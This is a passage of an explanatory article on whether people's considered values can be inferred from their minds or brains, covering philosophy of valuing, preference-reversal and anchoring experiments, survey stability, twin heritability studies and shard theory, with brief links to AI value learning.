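# Can a person's considered values be inferred from their mind or brain, and what happens when their preferences change?

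## What does it mean to infer a person's considered values?

A person's considered values are what they would stand by after thinking things over with good information. Inferring them means working them out from evidence about the person. This is hard because people's actions only partly fit what they say matters to them, and because people change over the years. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long worked on parts of the problem, and computer scientists have joined them as they try to build machines that act on someone's behalf. They disagree about whether a mind or brain contains anything from which an observer could determine the person's considered values.

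### Wants, preferences and values

A want is any pull towards doing or getting something. A preference ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective, comparative evaluation, unlike a judgement about a single item, such as "this is good". Preferences belong to a particular person at a particular time, so someone can prefer coffee to tea at breakfast and tea to coffee in the afternoon. A stated value is what a person says matters to them when asked. It may also be a considered value, or the person may just be being polite or repeating a phrase from childhood.

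Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, gave the classic argument that wanting and valuing can come apart. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing whatever to be said for doing it. More often a person sees some good in both options and feels the stronger pull towards the one she ranks lower. "What she most wants" can then mean her strongest desire or the thing she values most. Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good life. Considered values add good information to that test. (Philosophers dispute whether there is always a fact about where reflection would lead.)

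On this account, values are hard to infer from behaviour. Knowing what someone wants does not show whether the want expresses a value. I may want to eat because I am hungry, because I care about my health, or both, and my behaviour may look the same in each case. Moral language is also unreliable evidence. Watson describes a man raised to think that divorce is always to be avoided, whose aversion persists although he now sees no justification for staying married. He may even say that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty, but Watson attributes the aversion to his upbringing, not his values. A strong desire can also influence a person's judgement while it lasts, so it matters when someone asks what the person values.

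Harry Frankfurt had proposed a different test in 1971, under which a want is truly a person's own when the person also wants to be moved by it. A smoker's craving for a cigarette fails this test if the smoker doesn't want to be moved by it. Watson replied that a want about a want is still a want, so it only adds another competing desire to an inner conflict. He thought people usually begin by asking which course of action is worth taking, and their attitudes to their own desires follow from the answer. An observer applying Frankfurt's test would therefore look for how people regard their own desires, while one following Watson would look for their judgements about what is worth doing.

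### Mara's weekends

Mara, an invented person, says that family comes first. In one year she works on 40 of 50 weekends and spends the other 10 at home. At least four interpretations fit these facts.

A person may be wrong about what she values. Perhaps she grew up in a house where everybody said family came first and has repeated it ever since, but would put her work first if she thought about it honestly.

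Or Mara may be weak-willed. She judges sincerely, but acts out of habit or fear of her manager. Watson would say that the considerations behind her judgements differ from those that move her to act. But he also held that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act on it, that would count against their holding it. Mara spent only ten weekends at home, but that is enough for her claim to pass this test.

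She may also work for her family's sake, because the overtime pays for the house or a child's treatment. In that case her words and conduct do not conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room or build a shelter. Similarly, counting the weekends she works leaves out her reason for working them.

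Finally, Mara may have no settled view. If a week of thought would lead her to a single answer, there is something to infer, even though she hasn't worked it out yet. But a week of thought might lead her to either of two answers, and nothing about her now determines which. Or work and family may offer her goods so different that she couldn't rank them however long she thought.

The choice between these readings matters in practice. A friend who thinks Mara is weak-willed might help her leave the office on Fridays. But if she is working to pay for a child's treatment, that help would hurt the people she is trying to look after.

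### Evidence, and a rule for using it

Mara's internal states are whatever goes on in her mind or brain, as distinct from what she says and does. They include her memories of her parents' absences, the guilt she feels on a Saturday morning, and the activity of her neurons. They also include her dispositions, such as a readiness to take a job with shorter hours if someone offered one. A disposition shows only in the right circumstances, so it can go unobserved for years. A scanner can record some neural activity as it happens.

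Inferring a value takes evidence and a rule for getting from the evidence to the value. One such rule is "People value most whatever gets most of their free time." Applied to Mara's 40 weekends, it implies that she puts work first. Another rule, "Trust what people sincerely say over what they habitually do," implies the opposite from the same facts. Each rule contains a normative assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, and observing more of Mara's weekends will not supply that assumption. Formal models of choice make this difficulty exact. One way to avoid it is to define preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states, so that Mara prefers working because she works. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, but most economists did not go that far.

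There are four kinds of evidence about Mara's values: the choices she made when she had alternatives; her learning history, meaning what she grew up with and what she has been rewarded or punished for since; what she tells a friend or a questionnaire; and recordings of her brain activity while she looks at options or decides between them. These can conflict. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) discusses the well-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, and notes that circumstances and trade-offs can keep people from acting as they would like. Mara's calendar calls for the same caution, because we don't know how free she was to refuse the work.

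What this evidence can show depends on what values are, and there are three main positions. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces them with a comparison from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first position is that values exist as body temperature does, and people report them with some error. The second is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Both assume that values are already stored in the mind. The third, which Slovic favours, is that people construct their preferences when a question or a choice requires them. If that is right, there may be no specific preference to read from the mind beforehand.

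The remaining position treats values as learned dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to favour some things over others. Experience forms these tendencies and can keep changing them. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, cites the resources devoted to schooling and public-awareness campaigns when explaining why lawyers should care how preferences form. Watson's example of the man with the aversion to divorce calls for caution about this position, because a person's history of learning can explain a tendency that they would disown.

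The positions can also be combined. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) holds that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, and that people must build specific preferences from more basic values. Mara's attachment to her family might be old and firm, even if she only forms her preference about this Saturday on Friday night.

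### Values now and values later

Even a perfect method for inferring what a person values now would not settle what to do if those values later change. Suppose an observer established beyond doubt that Mara, at 35, puts her career first on full reflection. At 50 she might put her family first, also on full reflection, and someone making plans for her would still have to decide which priority to follow. The possibility of change also makes inference harder, because when Mara's answer changes, an observer has to work out whether her values have changed or whether one of the answers was mistaken.

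Economists face these questions when they judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, assuming that this is a fair proxy for how much it improves their lives. Li reports the standard objections that preferences may rest on false information, or that people may have lowered them to suit poor circumstances. If Mara has stopped wanting free weekends because she never gets any, a survey of her wants will understate what she has lost.

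Doctors must sometimes decide for a patient who can no longer speak, and ask what that patient would have wanted. They must also divide scarce treatment among patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) imagine a health district that asks its doctors whether to spread resources equally across hospitals or to treat as many patients as possible. If a doctor chooses one option one day and the other the next, when nothing relevant has changed, the district can't base a policy on that doctor's answers.

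Designers of AI systems face this problem in value learning, the attempt to have a machine work out what people value from evidence about them. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A scheduling assistant that learned only from Mara's calendar, for example, would keep filling her weekends with work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, also relies on preferences. People compare a system's outputs, and a second model learns to score outputs as those people would. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that the mathematics behind the method assumes stable rewards, whereas human preferences keep drifting. The word "value" can also cause confusion, because in reinforcement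 learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, but researchers also use it for a moral principle.

### Retest consistency

Retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. It limits how well any method can predict a person's answers, because no method can reliably match answers that change from one time to the next.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 US adults questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey of attitudes, and repeated the questions two weeks later. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The researchers also gave a language model a two-hour interview with each participant and the participant's replies to other survey questions, then had it answer as that person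 would. It matched the participants' answers 72.8% of the time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a common correction for people's own inconsistency, which divides a method's accuracy by the person's retest consistency. A score of 1.0 means the method did as well as the person, and the model scored about 0.92. The same interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how participants would act in economic games played for real money, so the high score for survey answers does not carry over to behavior.

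A very good method could beat the benchmark score of 1.0. Suppose that Mara, when asked whether she would take a pay cut for free weekends, says yes nine times in ten and no the tenth time because of a passing mood. Any two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but an observer who always predicted "yes" would be right 90% of the time. Two of her answers agree less often because mood can affect either one, whereas it doesn't affect the observer's prediction. For correlations, the matching rule is that no predictor's correlation with a noisy measure can exceed the square root of that measure's reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) applies this rule to human ratings. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76, which puts the ceiling at about 0.87. The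 rule assumes that the noise is unpredictable. A device that tracked Mara's mood by the hour might exceed the ceiling, but it would be predicting her next answer, moods included, rather than what she stands by.

Consistency also varies with the question. Boerstler and colleagues asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same pairs in as many as ten sessions over two weeks. In the second study, when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. They did so about 86% of the time for a harder pair, in which one patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited 5 years, while the other would gain 20 and had waited 7, with smaller differences in other respects. Across the controversial pairs in both studies, participants departed from their usual answer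 roughly 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Answers therefore vary most on the questions where a helper would most want guidance, and Mara's choice between work and family is surely one of those.

A person can be unsure about an action without being unsure about the value behind it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) makes this distinction, noting that someone could consistently favor equality over efficiency in allocating resources and still go back and forth between two particular patients. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Mara could tell every interviewer for twenty years that family comes first, and pass any retest, but be wrong about herself the whole time.

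## Are preferences stored in the mind or made up when someone asks?

When a person's answers vary from week to week, an observer needs to know whether she is misreporting a stored preference or making up a new one each time. Averaging many answers brings the observer closer to a stored preference, but if she makes up each answer, the average may not match any preference she holds.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) observe in *Constructive Alignment* that much AI research implicitly assumes preferences are stored in the mind, which makes people easier to model. Experimenters can test this assumption. If the mind stores a ranking of options, different ways of asking about it should produce the same order, apart from random errors, and irrelevant facts shouldn't shift the answers in a predictable direction.

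### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, gave people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. People chose the bet they preferred from each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

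A male college student whom Lichtenstein interviewed after one experiment had seen this pair three times:

| | If he wins | If he loses | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | −150 points (25 in 36) | about 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | −100 points (1 in 36) | about 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

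One participant chose Bet B every time but always bid more for Bet A. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

No single ranking yields both answers. Suppose the student's mind held one list ranking every bet and every sum of points, and each bid was the sum he considered exactly as good as the bet. His last bids were 550 points for Bet A and 400 for Bet B. Since he would rather have more points, Bet A must rank above Bet B, but he chose Bet B over Bet A. Someone who acted on all these answers could lose points indefinitely. Holding Bet A, he would swap it for Bet B, sell Bet B for 400 points, and buy Bet A back for 550, losing 150 points each time.

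Random error doesn't explain this well, since the student gave the same pattern three times, and reversals in the opposite direction are much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic traced the pattern to how people handle the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward to allow for the odds and the possible loss. Usually the adjustment is too small, so a big prize leads to a high price. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, and the odds count for more. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported reversals among gamblers in Las Vegas too, including for bets that lose money on average. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own experiments, hoping to show that the effect would vanish under proper economic conditions, but it persisted.

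A defender of the stored view can still say that the student really preferred Bet B, as he chose it, and that the 1,600-point prize distorted his prices. Someone else could say that the prices were right and the near-certainty of winning distorted his choice. His bids and choices fit both accounts, so picking one requires a normative assumption. The two bets also had almost the same average payoff, so the student might have had no stored preference between them and still have had a very firm one for either bet over a certain loss.

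### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

People buy less when the price rises and pay more for better quality, and economists often infer from such sensible responses to changes that people have stable preferences. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) argued that this inference is unsafe.

Fifty-five business students saw six products without their prices, which averaged about $70 in shops. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each product. A random draw could lead to a real sale at a price that did not depend on the stated maximum, so nobody gained by overstating or understating it.

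The digits have nothing to do with wine or chocolate, but they had a large effect on what students offered:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
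| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Psychologists use the term "anchor" for a number that pulls later answers towards it. The students' relative valuations were still very orderly, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

Ariely and colleagues explain how both can happen. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 as reasonable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her number ends in 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine. She has no settled answer, but she has to give one and happens to say yes. She then values the rare wine at more than $25 because it is better, and keeps her later prices consistent with these answers. Another student with the same tastes and a number ending in 07 would build an equally consistent set of prices at a lower level.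 An economist who saw only one student's answers would find no inconsistency in them.

The same thing happened with an experience that students could sample first. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people at MIT a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for further screams of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and the gap did not close as they heard more of the noise.

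The economist Gary Becker made this point much earlier, without any psychology, in an argument the paper cites. If shoppers filled their baskets at random with whatever they could afford, a rise in the price of chocolate would lead them to buy less of it on average, because they could afford less. Their purchases would respond to prices as economic theory predicts, even though these imagined shoppers have no preferences.

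In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers reported that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. People may have no stored judgment of whether such an experience is good or bad, let alone a stored price for it.

### What happened when others repeated the anchoring studies

Later researchers mostly found smaller effects, and some found none. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reviews these studies. A Swedish team found anchoring for five of six products in 2010. Two years later, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found it for none of six, and their students with high numbers offered slightly less than those with low numbers. Yoon and colleagues also ran the experiment with 116 students. For the products most like those in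 the 2003 experiment, students with numbers in the top fifth offered 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in 2003. Across all the products, an extra dollar on the anchor raised the average offer by about 19 cents.

The noise experiment has had a similar history. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List) repeated it, found a weaker effect, and urged caution about striking first results in general. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A small replication with a wide margin of error can miss statistical significance without contradicting the original.

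Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) ran a much larger test in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. They gave 316 people in Amsterdam a bottle of wine each and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell at that price and then named their lowest acceptable price. Those who rolled high numbers asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low ones asked for €5.79, a gap that chance could easily produce.

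Ioannidis and colleagues in Amsterdam then compared 19 studies and proposed an explanation for the mixed results. Anchors moved valuations when people could take the number as a clue to the price, and had no effect when people could see that it was random. In one earlier experiment, about a third of participants thought that even a social security number was informative. Yoon and colleagues had found no difference between social security digits and numbers that students drew from a deck of cards, which seems to count against this explanation. The Amsterdam team answers that the students with cards did not know for certain that the numbers were unrelated to the real prices.

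If they are right, the 2003 result partly reflects people's knowledge of prices rather than their tastes. A sensible shopper won't pay more for a wine than the shop charges, so a hint that the price is high can raise her offer without changing how much she likes the wine. This explanation works less well for the scream, which has no shop price.

Two broader reviews also indicate that anchoring is real, but that a random number probably moves the price of an ordinary product by much less than the original table suggests. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices because strong, consistent early findings had been followed by weaker, less consistent ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 results from every kind of numerical judgment, puts the average gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups at about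 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, and also when people have money at stake. The 2003 experiment used random numbers and real money.

### Is there anything to retrieve?

The experiments so far concern prices and bets, but Nick Chater, a British behavioural scientist, extends the constructed view to all of mental life in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that there are no hidden beliefs, motives or values beneath our passing thoughts. In his view, the brain improvises them as they are needed, so fast that we think we are looking them up.

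Chater thinks that introspection creates an illusion like one in vision. Readers feel that they see a whole page of print in detail. In eye-tracking experiments, a computer can replace all the text with rows of the letter x except for a small window that moves with the reader's gaze, and the reader notices nothing odd. Each word appears as soon as the reader looks for it, so the reader assumes it was in view all along. Similarly, a person who asks herself why she took a job gets an answer at once and supposes it was there before she asked. Chater also draws on choice blindness, in which people explain and defend choices they never made. And he compares real people with Anna Karenina. Readers can argue about what she wanted deep down, but there is no fact of the matter beyond what Tolstoy wrote, and Chater believes there is likewise no hidden fact about what real people want deep down.

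Chater argues that people don't behave randomly because each improvised thought leaves traces in memory, and later thoughts draw on them as precedents. The student who had once agreed to pay $25 for wine, for example, might draw on that decision in later ones. On this account, a person's character is a tradition built from their past improvisations.

Those traces support the best argument against Chater. If a woman's memories lead her to the same answer whenever she considers whether to leave her children for a better job, then something stored in her determines the answer, and an observer who knew enough about it could predict what she would say. Chater can reply that she stores memories of particular episodes, not a value, and that a different question would bring up different episodes. This reply works when her memories favor different answers, but when they all favor the same one, the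 two sides seem to disagree about little except whether to call her value "stored".

Philosophers who follow Gilbert Ryle would deny that values must be stored items. A glass is brittle because it would shatter if dropped, and nobody expects to find the brittleness somewhere inside it. Similarly, valuing one's family might consist in being ready to act, feel and judge in certain ways across many situations. Failing to find a stored entry reading "family first" would then not be evidence that someone doesn't value their family. The comparison with Anna Karenina is weak for a related reason. A living person's brain and body will settle what she does tomorrow, but nothing settles what Anna would have done in a scene Tolstoy left out.

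The evidence is also limited because experiments on improvised preferences mostly use things that people care little about, such as jam, wine, photographs of strangers and small bets. These experiments show that people can mistake an improvised answer for a remembered one, but not whether parents improvise their concern for their children, which experimenters could not ethically test in the same way. Chater is probably right that people overestimate how much they retrieve from memory, but his evidence does not cover their strongest attachments.

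### Preferences that people discover by practice

Charles Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, offered a different defence of stable preferences in 1996. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. In an unfamiliar task, they first act impulsively and with little foresight. With repetition, feedback and real stakes, their choices become consistent. Later, they also take into account that other people are choosing sensibly. On this view, reversals and anchoring occur mainly in the first stage, and experimenters find them because they study people who are new to the task.

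The economist John List found support for this in an experiment at a sports-card show. He was testing the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more once you own it. List gave visitors and professional dealers one of two pieces of sports memorabilia of similar value, picked at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half would have received the piece they liked less, so about half should have swapped if ownership made no difference. Nearly half of the dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did. Because people without the bias might simply be more likely to become dealers, List also followed some visitors over time, and found that those who had traded more had become more willing to swap.

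Experience seems to weaken anchoring too. In a field experiment from Ioannidis and colleagues' collection, List and two colleagues found that people given high anchors asked for only about 6% more than people given low ones. Among the collection's studies whose anchors might have seemed informative, the effect was also smaller for familiar goods such as chocolate and books than for unfamiliar ones such as foul-tasting drinks.

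But steady answers after practice don't prove that people have discovered preferences they already had. When Ariely and colleagues had people bid in an auction for payment to hear the annoying noise, the arbitrary starting price continued to influence them. The Amsterdam participants named a price for the wine, then traded it in groups of two or eight. Afterwards, their prices were closer to those of the people they had traded with. The average distance from the group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64, and people in groups of eight gave less weight to their own earlier price. They may have learned what wine costs, or they may have followed the others. But if each person had been discovering a private taste, there would be no particular reason for a group's prices to converge. Plott's hypothesis and Ariely and colleagues' account based on precedents both predict that experienced people will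 be consistent. They differ on whether the same person would have developed the same preferences after different early experiences, which experimenters can test only for minor preferences.

### Durable opinions and improvised ones in 544 survey questions

Moral, religious and political views are closer to considered values than preferences about bets or wine, and some surveys ask the same people about these views repeatedly over several years. In the sociology dissertation *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley (2021) analysed 544 questions from ten such American surveys to find out whether the answers were lasting opinions or temporary constructs.

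Earlier work, including Kiley's own, had found that most adults have settled dispositions: their answers fluctuate but return to a personal baseline. That finding doesn't settle whether preferences are stored or made up, because a person who answers more or less at random also has a steady average. So Kiley used answers from three rounds of interviews to distinguish three kinds of people on each question. Opinion holders stay on one side of the question, though they may move between "agree" and "strongly agree". Vacillating changers make up a new answer each time. Durable changers switch sides once and don't switch back.

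We can't directly observe who belongs to which group, because a vacillator can agree three times by chance. But in this scheme, only a vacillator would agree, then disagree, then agree again. The more patterns like this a question produces, the more vacillators there must be, and the more of the seemingly steady answers must be due to chance. Kiley's statistical model corrects for this by repeatedly assigning people to groups and re-estimating how each group answers, until the estimates stabilize.

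Even on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, among the most prominent political issues when the question was asked between 2006 and 2014, the model classified 44% of people as vacillators, 51% as opinion holders and 5% as durable changers. Vacillators gave no opinion about a quarter of the time, and when they did give one, they supported the right to marry in 44% of cases. At those rates, roughly one vacillator in ten would take the same side in all three interviews by chance.

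Over the full set of questions, vacillators outnumbered opinion holders more often than not. On most questions more than 30% of people held a stable opinion, and on some about 70% did. Durable change was rare: below 5% of people on about half the questions, and above 10% on only 17% of them. (How much values change over a whole lifetime is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

Kiley tested whether vacillators also have fixed views, but near the middle of the scale, so that small errors move their answers from one side to the other. He measured how far each person's answers moved. On the marriage question, vacillators' answers varied about three times as much as opinion holders' did, and about a quarter of the opinions they gave were "strong" ones. Fixed views could explain this only if some people made far larger errors than others on the same simple question. One weakness of the model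 is that it would count a person who sincerely changed her mind twice in four years as a vacillator.

People with stable opinions tended to hold them more strongly. Across the survey questions, opinion holders were more likely than vacillators to choose the "strong" answer, and on the marriage question they did so 73% of the time. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol note in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* that earlier research gave only mixed support to the idea that other signs of strength, such as certainty or a lack of mixed feelings, predict stable opinions. Kiley found little evidence that some people are steadier than others in general. Holding a stable opinion on one question barely predicted holding one on another, with an average correlation of 0.04, though stability did cluster among related issues such as civil liberties.

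People's answers were more stable on specific questions, such as whether extramarital sex is wrong, than on general questions about morality or ideology. This is some evidence against the view that values are firm and only particular preferences waver. Kiley suggests that people derive principles from particular cases and have trouble reconciling those cases. Vague wording may also contribute, because two people, or one person on two days, can read a general question differently.

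### Which preferences each view fits

The political scientist John Zaller proposed a way to combine the two views, and Kiley's results fit it well. In Zaller's account, people store considerations (arguments, feelings and memories), many of which conflict, and they answer a question using the ones it brings to mind. If nearly all of a person's considerations favour one side, she will give the same answer every time, so her preference is in effect stored. If they are evenly balanced, her answer will depend on the question's wording or on what she has heard recently.

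On this account, the stored view fits preferences between familiar things when the person finds one clearly better, such as the keyboard over the trackball. It also fits trades she has made many times and specific opinions she holds strongly. The constructed view fits money values, unfamiliar experiences, close calls between options with different merits, and general questions she has never had to settle. Which view fits also depends on the person, because many people have durable views on questions where others improvise.

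Mara could have both a stored preference and a made-up one about the same weekend. She may prefer a free Saturday to a Saturday at the office, other things being equal, as reliably as she prefers good wine to bad. But if someone asks how much pay she would give up for it, she may have only a wide range of acceptable figures and settle on one based on the first number anybody mentions. Her later answers would then be consistent with that figure, and even a careful observer could mistake it for the price she puts on time with her family. To check, the observer would have to start from a different number, or ask her to choose between options instead of naming a price, and see whether her answer stayed the same.

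## How much of what people value comes from genes and how much from experience?

If an observer can't rely on Mara's answers about what her weekends are worth, they could look at how she came to have her values. In this developmental approach, the observer studies what she was born with and what she has learned since. If they learn enough, they might even be able to predict her answers to questions nobody has asked her. Twin studies give a rough idea of how much genes matter, and theories of learning are attempts to explain how experience accounts for the rest.

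### Estimating heritability from twins

Most of these studies measure what the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls basic values, ten broad life goals such as security, achievement and benevolence. In a typical questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it very important to help those around them, and answer "How much like you is this person?" for each one.

Researchers then compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people, as ordinary siblings do. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together. If identical twins give more similar answers than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

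Suppose that identical twins' scores for benevolence correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25 (both numbers are invented). Let A be the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, C the share from surroundings that make twins alike, and E the rest. Then:

- for identical twins, A + C = 0.45
- for fraternal twins, ½A + C = 0.25

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.20, so the heritability A is 2(0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. The shared environment C is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and E is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

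E covers everything that makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends or an illness that only one of them had. It also includes measurement error, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* points out. A person who makes up a new answer each time someone asks therefore adds to E, even if no experience has changed her values.

The calculation assumes that identical twins are not treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If they are, the formula counts the extra similarity as genetic. The calculation also assumes that people don't choose partners who resemble them genetically. When they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the heritability estimate is too low.

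Finally, it assumes that the effects of genes simply add up. In one German study, identical twins correlated at 0.47 on achievement and same-sex fraternal twins at only 0.03, which would give a heritability of 0.88 and an impossible negative estimate of −0.41 for the effect of shared environment. Some genes may matter only in combinations, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins seldom do. The low correlation for same-sex fraternal twins could also be due to chance, since opposite-sex fraternal twins in the same study correlated at 0.22.

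### What twin studies of values have found

*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) reports a German study that gave questionnaires to 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and to most of their parents. Data from twins alone can't separate the effects of parents' genes from those of upbringing. With the parents included, the researchers estimated that genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, averaged over eight values. Parents' influence beyond their genes accounted for about 1%, other surroundings that twins shared for 7%, and everything else for 65%. After a correction for measurement error, the genetic share rose to 37% and the share for everything else fell to 50%.

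Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, studied 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33. Their ten heritability estimates average 23%, close to the German figure, but the two studies disagree about particular values:

| Value | Heritability, German children | Heritability, Australian adults (95% confidence interval) |
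|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 47% | 0% (0 to 25%) |
| Benevolence | 40% | 28% (4 to 42%) |
| Self-direction | 39% | 15% (0 to 42%) |
| Conformity | 27% | 38% (20 to 50%) |
| Stimulation | 23% | 19% (0 to 33%) |
| Power | 21% | 11% (0 to 39%) |
| Hedonism | 12% | 18% (0 to 36%) |
| Security | 0% | 31% (0 to 44%) |

Achievement is the most heritable value in the German study but not heritable in the Australian one, while security is moderately heritable only in the Australian one. Age might explain some of this disagreement, but the Australian intervals are so wide that only three of the ten exclude zero. Genes probably explain about a quarter of the measured differences in values on average, but these two studies can't show which values genes affect most.

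*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, reports significant heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7% and generally weaker effects of the family environment. That range leaves out estimates too small to reach significance, so it makes values look more heritable than they are. Public service motivation may be an exception. Florczak (2022), in *Exploring the foundational origins of public service motivation*, compared 1,035 pairs of twins and traced differences in this motivation to individual experience, not genes, although related forms of concern for others show a sizeable genetic component.

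Relatives' values are therefore a weak guide to a person's own. If identical twins correlate at 0.45, one twin's score accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the other's (0.45 squared). Correlations between parents and children in the German study were mostly between 0.05 and 0.20, so a parent's score usually accounts for at most 4% of the variation in a child's.

### What a heritability figure leaves open

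A heritability of 0.40 means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation between people in one population at one time. It does not mean that 40% of Mara's concern for her family comes from her genes. If all parents cared equally about their children's survival, there would be no variation to explain, however much that concern depended on genes. Kandler and colleagues found that both parents and children rated benevolence among their most important values and power as the least important. Twin comparisons can't explain a ranking that nearly everyone shares, and parents may well be teaching it.

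Heritability also doesn't show where a value is located in the genome or the brain. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) used 206,516 DNA variants to calculate a genetic score for neuroticism, a tendency to be tense and moody, in 81 students. The score's correlations with the ten values roughly formed the pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts, in which opposing values such as self-direction and conformity relate to a trait in opposite ways. But the score explained only 0.6% of the differences in neuroticism between people in the far larger study it came from, so it is too weak to infer an individual student's values.

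Heritable values can also change. Genes often work through a person's surroundings, and the twin method counts the result as genetic. Suppose a girl is born with a cautious temperament, and her parents praise her for obeying rules. If she comes to value conformity, their praise helped cause it, and she might have valued conformity less with other parents.

### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how experience could build values from simple inborn parts. They wanted to know how an AI system might come to care about things in the world, and humans were their only example of a learning process that reliably produces such concern.

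Proponents of shard theory assume that people are born with reward circuits that respond to simple things, such as a sweet taste, and that the detailed wiring of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is mostly random at birth. The brain then learns in two ways. It keeps predicting what will happen next, which gradually gives it a model of the world. It also learns by reinforcement, so thoughts and actions that led to a reward become more likely in similar situations. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, therefore treats a person's learned values as the joint result of reward circuitry and experience.

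Pope and Turner illustrate this with a baby and a pouch of apple juice. She sips some juice, the sugar sets off a reward, and she becomes more likely to grab a pouch when she sees one. Later, when she can keep track of things out of sight, she happens to turn around, finds the juice behind her and drinks it, which reinforces turning around too. When she learns to plan, these habits start to favour plans that she expects to end with juice. A "shard" is a set of such influences with a common history of reward.

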